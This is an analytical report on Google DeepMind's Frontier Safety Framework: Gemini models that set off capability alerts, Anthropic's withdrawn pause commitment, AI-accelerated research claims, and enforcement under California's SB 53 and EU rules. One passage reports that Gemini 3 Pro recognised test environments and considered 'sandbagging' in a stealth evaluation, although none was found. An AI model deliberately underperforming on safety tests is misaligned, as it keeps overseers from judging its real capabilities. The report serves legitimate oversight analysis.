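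Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said in early 2026 that he would support a pause in frontier development. The Future of Life Institute describes this and similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI as heavily conditional. They would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms that each could verify. A collective pause would prevent rivals from continuing while Google stopped, but support for one doesn't show what Google would do on its own if a model reached a CCL without adequate safeguards.

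### Anthropic made firmer promises and then withdrew one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once the usual example of the alternative. It set out packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels and required a higher level once a model crossed a capability threshold. In version 2.2, the one SaferAI scored, Anthropic also committed to pausing training of more capable models if it could not meet the required level.

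Even the company with the highest score had specified its safeguards mainly for less dangerous models. Stelling and colleagues found detailed measures for ASL-2, mostly descriptions of the intended result for ASL-3, and no defined standard for ASL-4. Mowshowitz had complained about the missing upper levels in 2024. These gaps lend some support to Google's view that later safeguards are hard to specify in advance.

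In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 and removed the promise to pause on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now only considers a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. The company has moved from hard commitments towards public goals, and it now separates the safeguards it plans for itself from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, must explicitly approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its own procedures. One reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic's framework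 a B-, the highest grade of any company.

Google could fairly take Anthropic's reversal as evidence for its own caution. Anthropic made the firmer promise and gave it up before competitors had bound themselves to a similar one, so a firm promise in a voluntary policy may last only until it becomes hard to keep. But one company's reversal is weak evidence, and the firmness of the promise did affect how the reversal went. Because Anthropic had plainly promised to pause, everyone could see when it withdrew the promise, and it published a long explanation that others could dispute. Google's promise had been vaguer from the start, and Google dropped the last of it without comment.

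## What has Google done when its models neared a threshold, and who can hold it to the text?

Between March 2025 and February 2026, at least four Gemini models crossed an alert threshold. Each time, Google eventually decided that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), and it kept safeguards in place. It did not report pausing work on any of them. This is consistent with the framework, because Google's firmest duties begin only at a CCL. The most important decision is therefore whether a model has reached one, and Google makes that decision itself.

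### Which models set off an alert

| Model | Domain | Test results | Google's ruling on the CCL | Response Google described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber | 6 of 12 hard challenges | Not reached | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Expert judgement across several tests | First "could not rule out", later not reached | Precautionary safeguards |
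| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 newer ones | Not reached | Continued safeguards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | Continued safeguards |

Most of this record comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In the cyber test, a model has to break into systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text. The 12 hard challenges are designed for experienced professionals, and a model passes one if any of its many attempts succeeds. After Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first alert, Google said in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family of models, that it would respond by testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

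Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the test, including two through unintended shortcuts that Google's experts decided to count as solutions. Google had already commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and the model completed none of them. Google concluded from this evidence, which it called preliminary, that the model was below the critical capability level (CCL).

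The ruling is plausible but less certain than the zero makes it look. The CCL concerns how much a model helps an attacker, and a human attacker can link the steps of an attack themselves. They might gain a lot by giving Gemini only the hardest steps, even if it can't complete the whole attack alone. Google's experts may have allowed for this, but Google didn't say what score on either test would count as reaching the CCL.

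Google published less about its cyber tests for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The relevant passage of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, contains no scores. Google tested the model further because its predecessor had set off the alert, and concluded that it was more capable than its predecessor but still below the CCL.

There is also some doubt about how far these tests can be trusted. Google found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one stealth test, the model considered whether to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Google looked for actual sandbagging and found none.

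### The biology alert that went away

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is built to reason for longer before answering, raised the most serious alert of the four models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, when version 2.0 of the framework was in force. At first, Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL. In such cases, its policy is to label the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and apply safeguards accordingly. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model was below the level. In its November report, Google did not explain what that analysis involved or say whether it had prepared a safety case while the answer was uncertain.

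Gemini 3 Pro followed in November and triggered no CBRN alert, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about planning cloning experiments and about the same on troubleshooting virology protocols. By then Google had changed how it assessed models, moving to version 3.0 of the framework and to a method "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", which gives less weight to what a model knows in isolation.

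The new method may well be better. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time, and that its answers lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models or with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which appears to report the same trial, found that AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. But Google published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from better evidence and how much from a higher threshold.

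### What Google disclosed about its safeguards

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with filters on users' requests, training to refuse harmful ones, and continual attempts by internal and outside testers to get past both. It judged that the cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed". It gave no refusal rate, no estimate of how much effort a determined user would need to get past them, and no RAND level for the protection of the weights. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans". The Gemini 3 Pro report contains no response plan, only a general description of the safeguards.

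Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon, devoting a chapter of its October 2026 safety report to tests of the model's misuse safeguards. The tests included how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's protections) in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology.

Google also released the model in stages. On 30 September it withheld Argon from the public, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). The first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who received the model without its usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). For those users, much of the protection had to come from the vetting. Version 3.1 allows Google to count a small, private audience as a reason to consider a release less risky, but does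 not require it to stage its next release the same way.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a short document that summarises a model's tests and limitations. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune, as they had a week earlier, that the company had tested the model before release and that a fuller report was "forthcoming".

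Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, the company promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon", and a technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. The technical report followed in June. In August, TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) described an open letter in which the lawmakers accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

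The critics were right about what mattered for safety. This was the first Gemini model to cross the cyber alert threshold, and members of the public were using it for weeks before they could learn that. Misuse of a model is just as harmful when the release is called a preview. Google could still fairly say that the framework set no deadline for publication, and it had some reason to save a long technical report for a finished product.

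Google's reporting was respectable once it appeared. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated its reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed, below Anthropic's but well above that of DeepSeek, which had published nothing. Google has since become more prompt. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, dates the release of Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026. Google updated the model's card that day, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, and published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

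### Is AI already speeding up AI research at Google?

Unlike the framework's other thresholds, the acceleration threshold requires Google to examine its own recent history. A model reaches it when Google has used the model to speed up AI development substantially beyond "historical rates". By the time anyone can confirm this, the model has already been in use inside the company. Google recommends RAND level 3 security for such a model.

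Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. It relied on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. Google ran five of them, with 16 two-hour attempts at each, and the model's overall score was far below the alert threshold. Google reasoned that a model so far from automating research could not be speeding it up substantially. That inference is weak, because engineers can work much faster with a tool that cannot finish their project alone. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google itself expects acceleration to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from a single model.

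Version 3.1 also allows Google to use data on its own progress to judge whether the threshold has been reached. The rationale is that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. For Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

If there was no significant acceleration, there can't have been a substantial one, so this amounts to a second ruling that Google had not reached the threshold. Less than seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave what seemed to be a different account. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor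 in the lab's growing capabilities and credited it with a faster release schedule. Faisal counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, and adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run without people.

Both accounts could be true. Google could release models more often without their capabilities improving faster, and three of the four models came out after Argon. An executive promoting a product has reason to stress self-improvement, while a company assessing itself has reason not to find that it needs stronger security. Kavukcuoglu's remarks don't prove that Google has crossed the threshold, but they are a good reason to repeat the assessment. Google does not appear to have published a new one.

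Outsiders can't determine whether a model has reached the threshold, because Google no longer ties it to a measurable rate of progress. Even if Google did, it would still have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power, which is difficult when both grow together.

### What California can enforce

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required Google to follow its own framework. The law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use, and must comply with that framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

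The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, so Google can satisfy the duty to publish with a framework full of "may" and "appropriate". It can also change the text later, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In September 2025, a few months before that rule took effect, Google removed the last mention of a pause and did not explain why. It would probably have to give reasons for a similar removal today.

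Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns that much revenue in under two minutes. The publicity and legal discovery would probably worry Google more than the fine.

Some violations would be fairly easy to prove. If Google publicly launched an entirely new frontier model without testing it against the CCLs, it would break a clear rule in version 3.1. It would also break a clear rule if its records showed that it had released a model without a safety case even though the model had reached the cyber CCL. Outsiders might not know about the records, but SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law.

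Suppose Google writes the safety case, accepts the risk, and releases the model with filters that testers can bypass in an hour. The attorney general would have to show that Google had failed to follow its framework, but the framework only requires Google to judge the remaining risk "acceptable", and Google did so. Under the framework, the safeguards it left out were ones it "may" include. If its security fell below the recommended level, Google could reply that it had "otherwise" assessed the security as adequate. To win, the state would probably need evidence that Google never made the judgement or did not believe it.

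Google's statements of fact may be easier to challenge in law than its promises. SB 53 forbids a company to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Internal data could contradict a finding that AI has not significantly accelerated research, but the lack of a definition of "historical rates" would help Google defend it.

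### What Europe can enforce

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies in more detail what a framework must contain. The Code is voluntary, but Google signed it in 2025, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must define tiers of risk, describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when their models will reach further tiers. Google gives no such estimates in the public text of version 3.1, though companies may give regulators more than they publish.

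Under the Code, a company should also say who is responsible for what. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and using independent assessors. Google's single paragraph on governance is far less detailed.

Google has accepted a stronger commitment to stopping under the Code than it now makes in its own framework. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. This restores part of the commitment to pause that Google removed from its framework. The company still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, but signatories must send their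 frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, whose staff can question the reasoning.

The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for violating the AI Act. For Alphabet, the maximum would exceed ten billion dollars. The Commission gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. By early December, neither it nor California's attorney general appeared to have taken any public action against Google over the framework.
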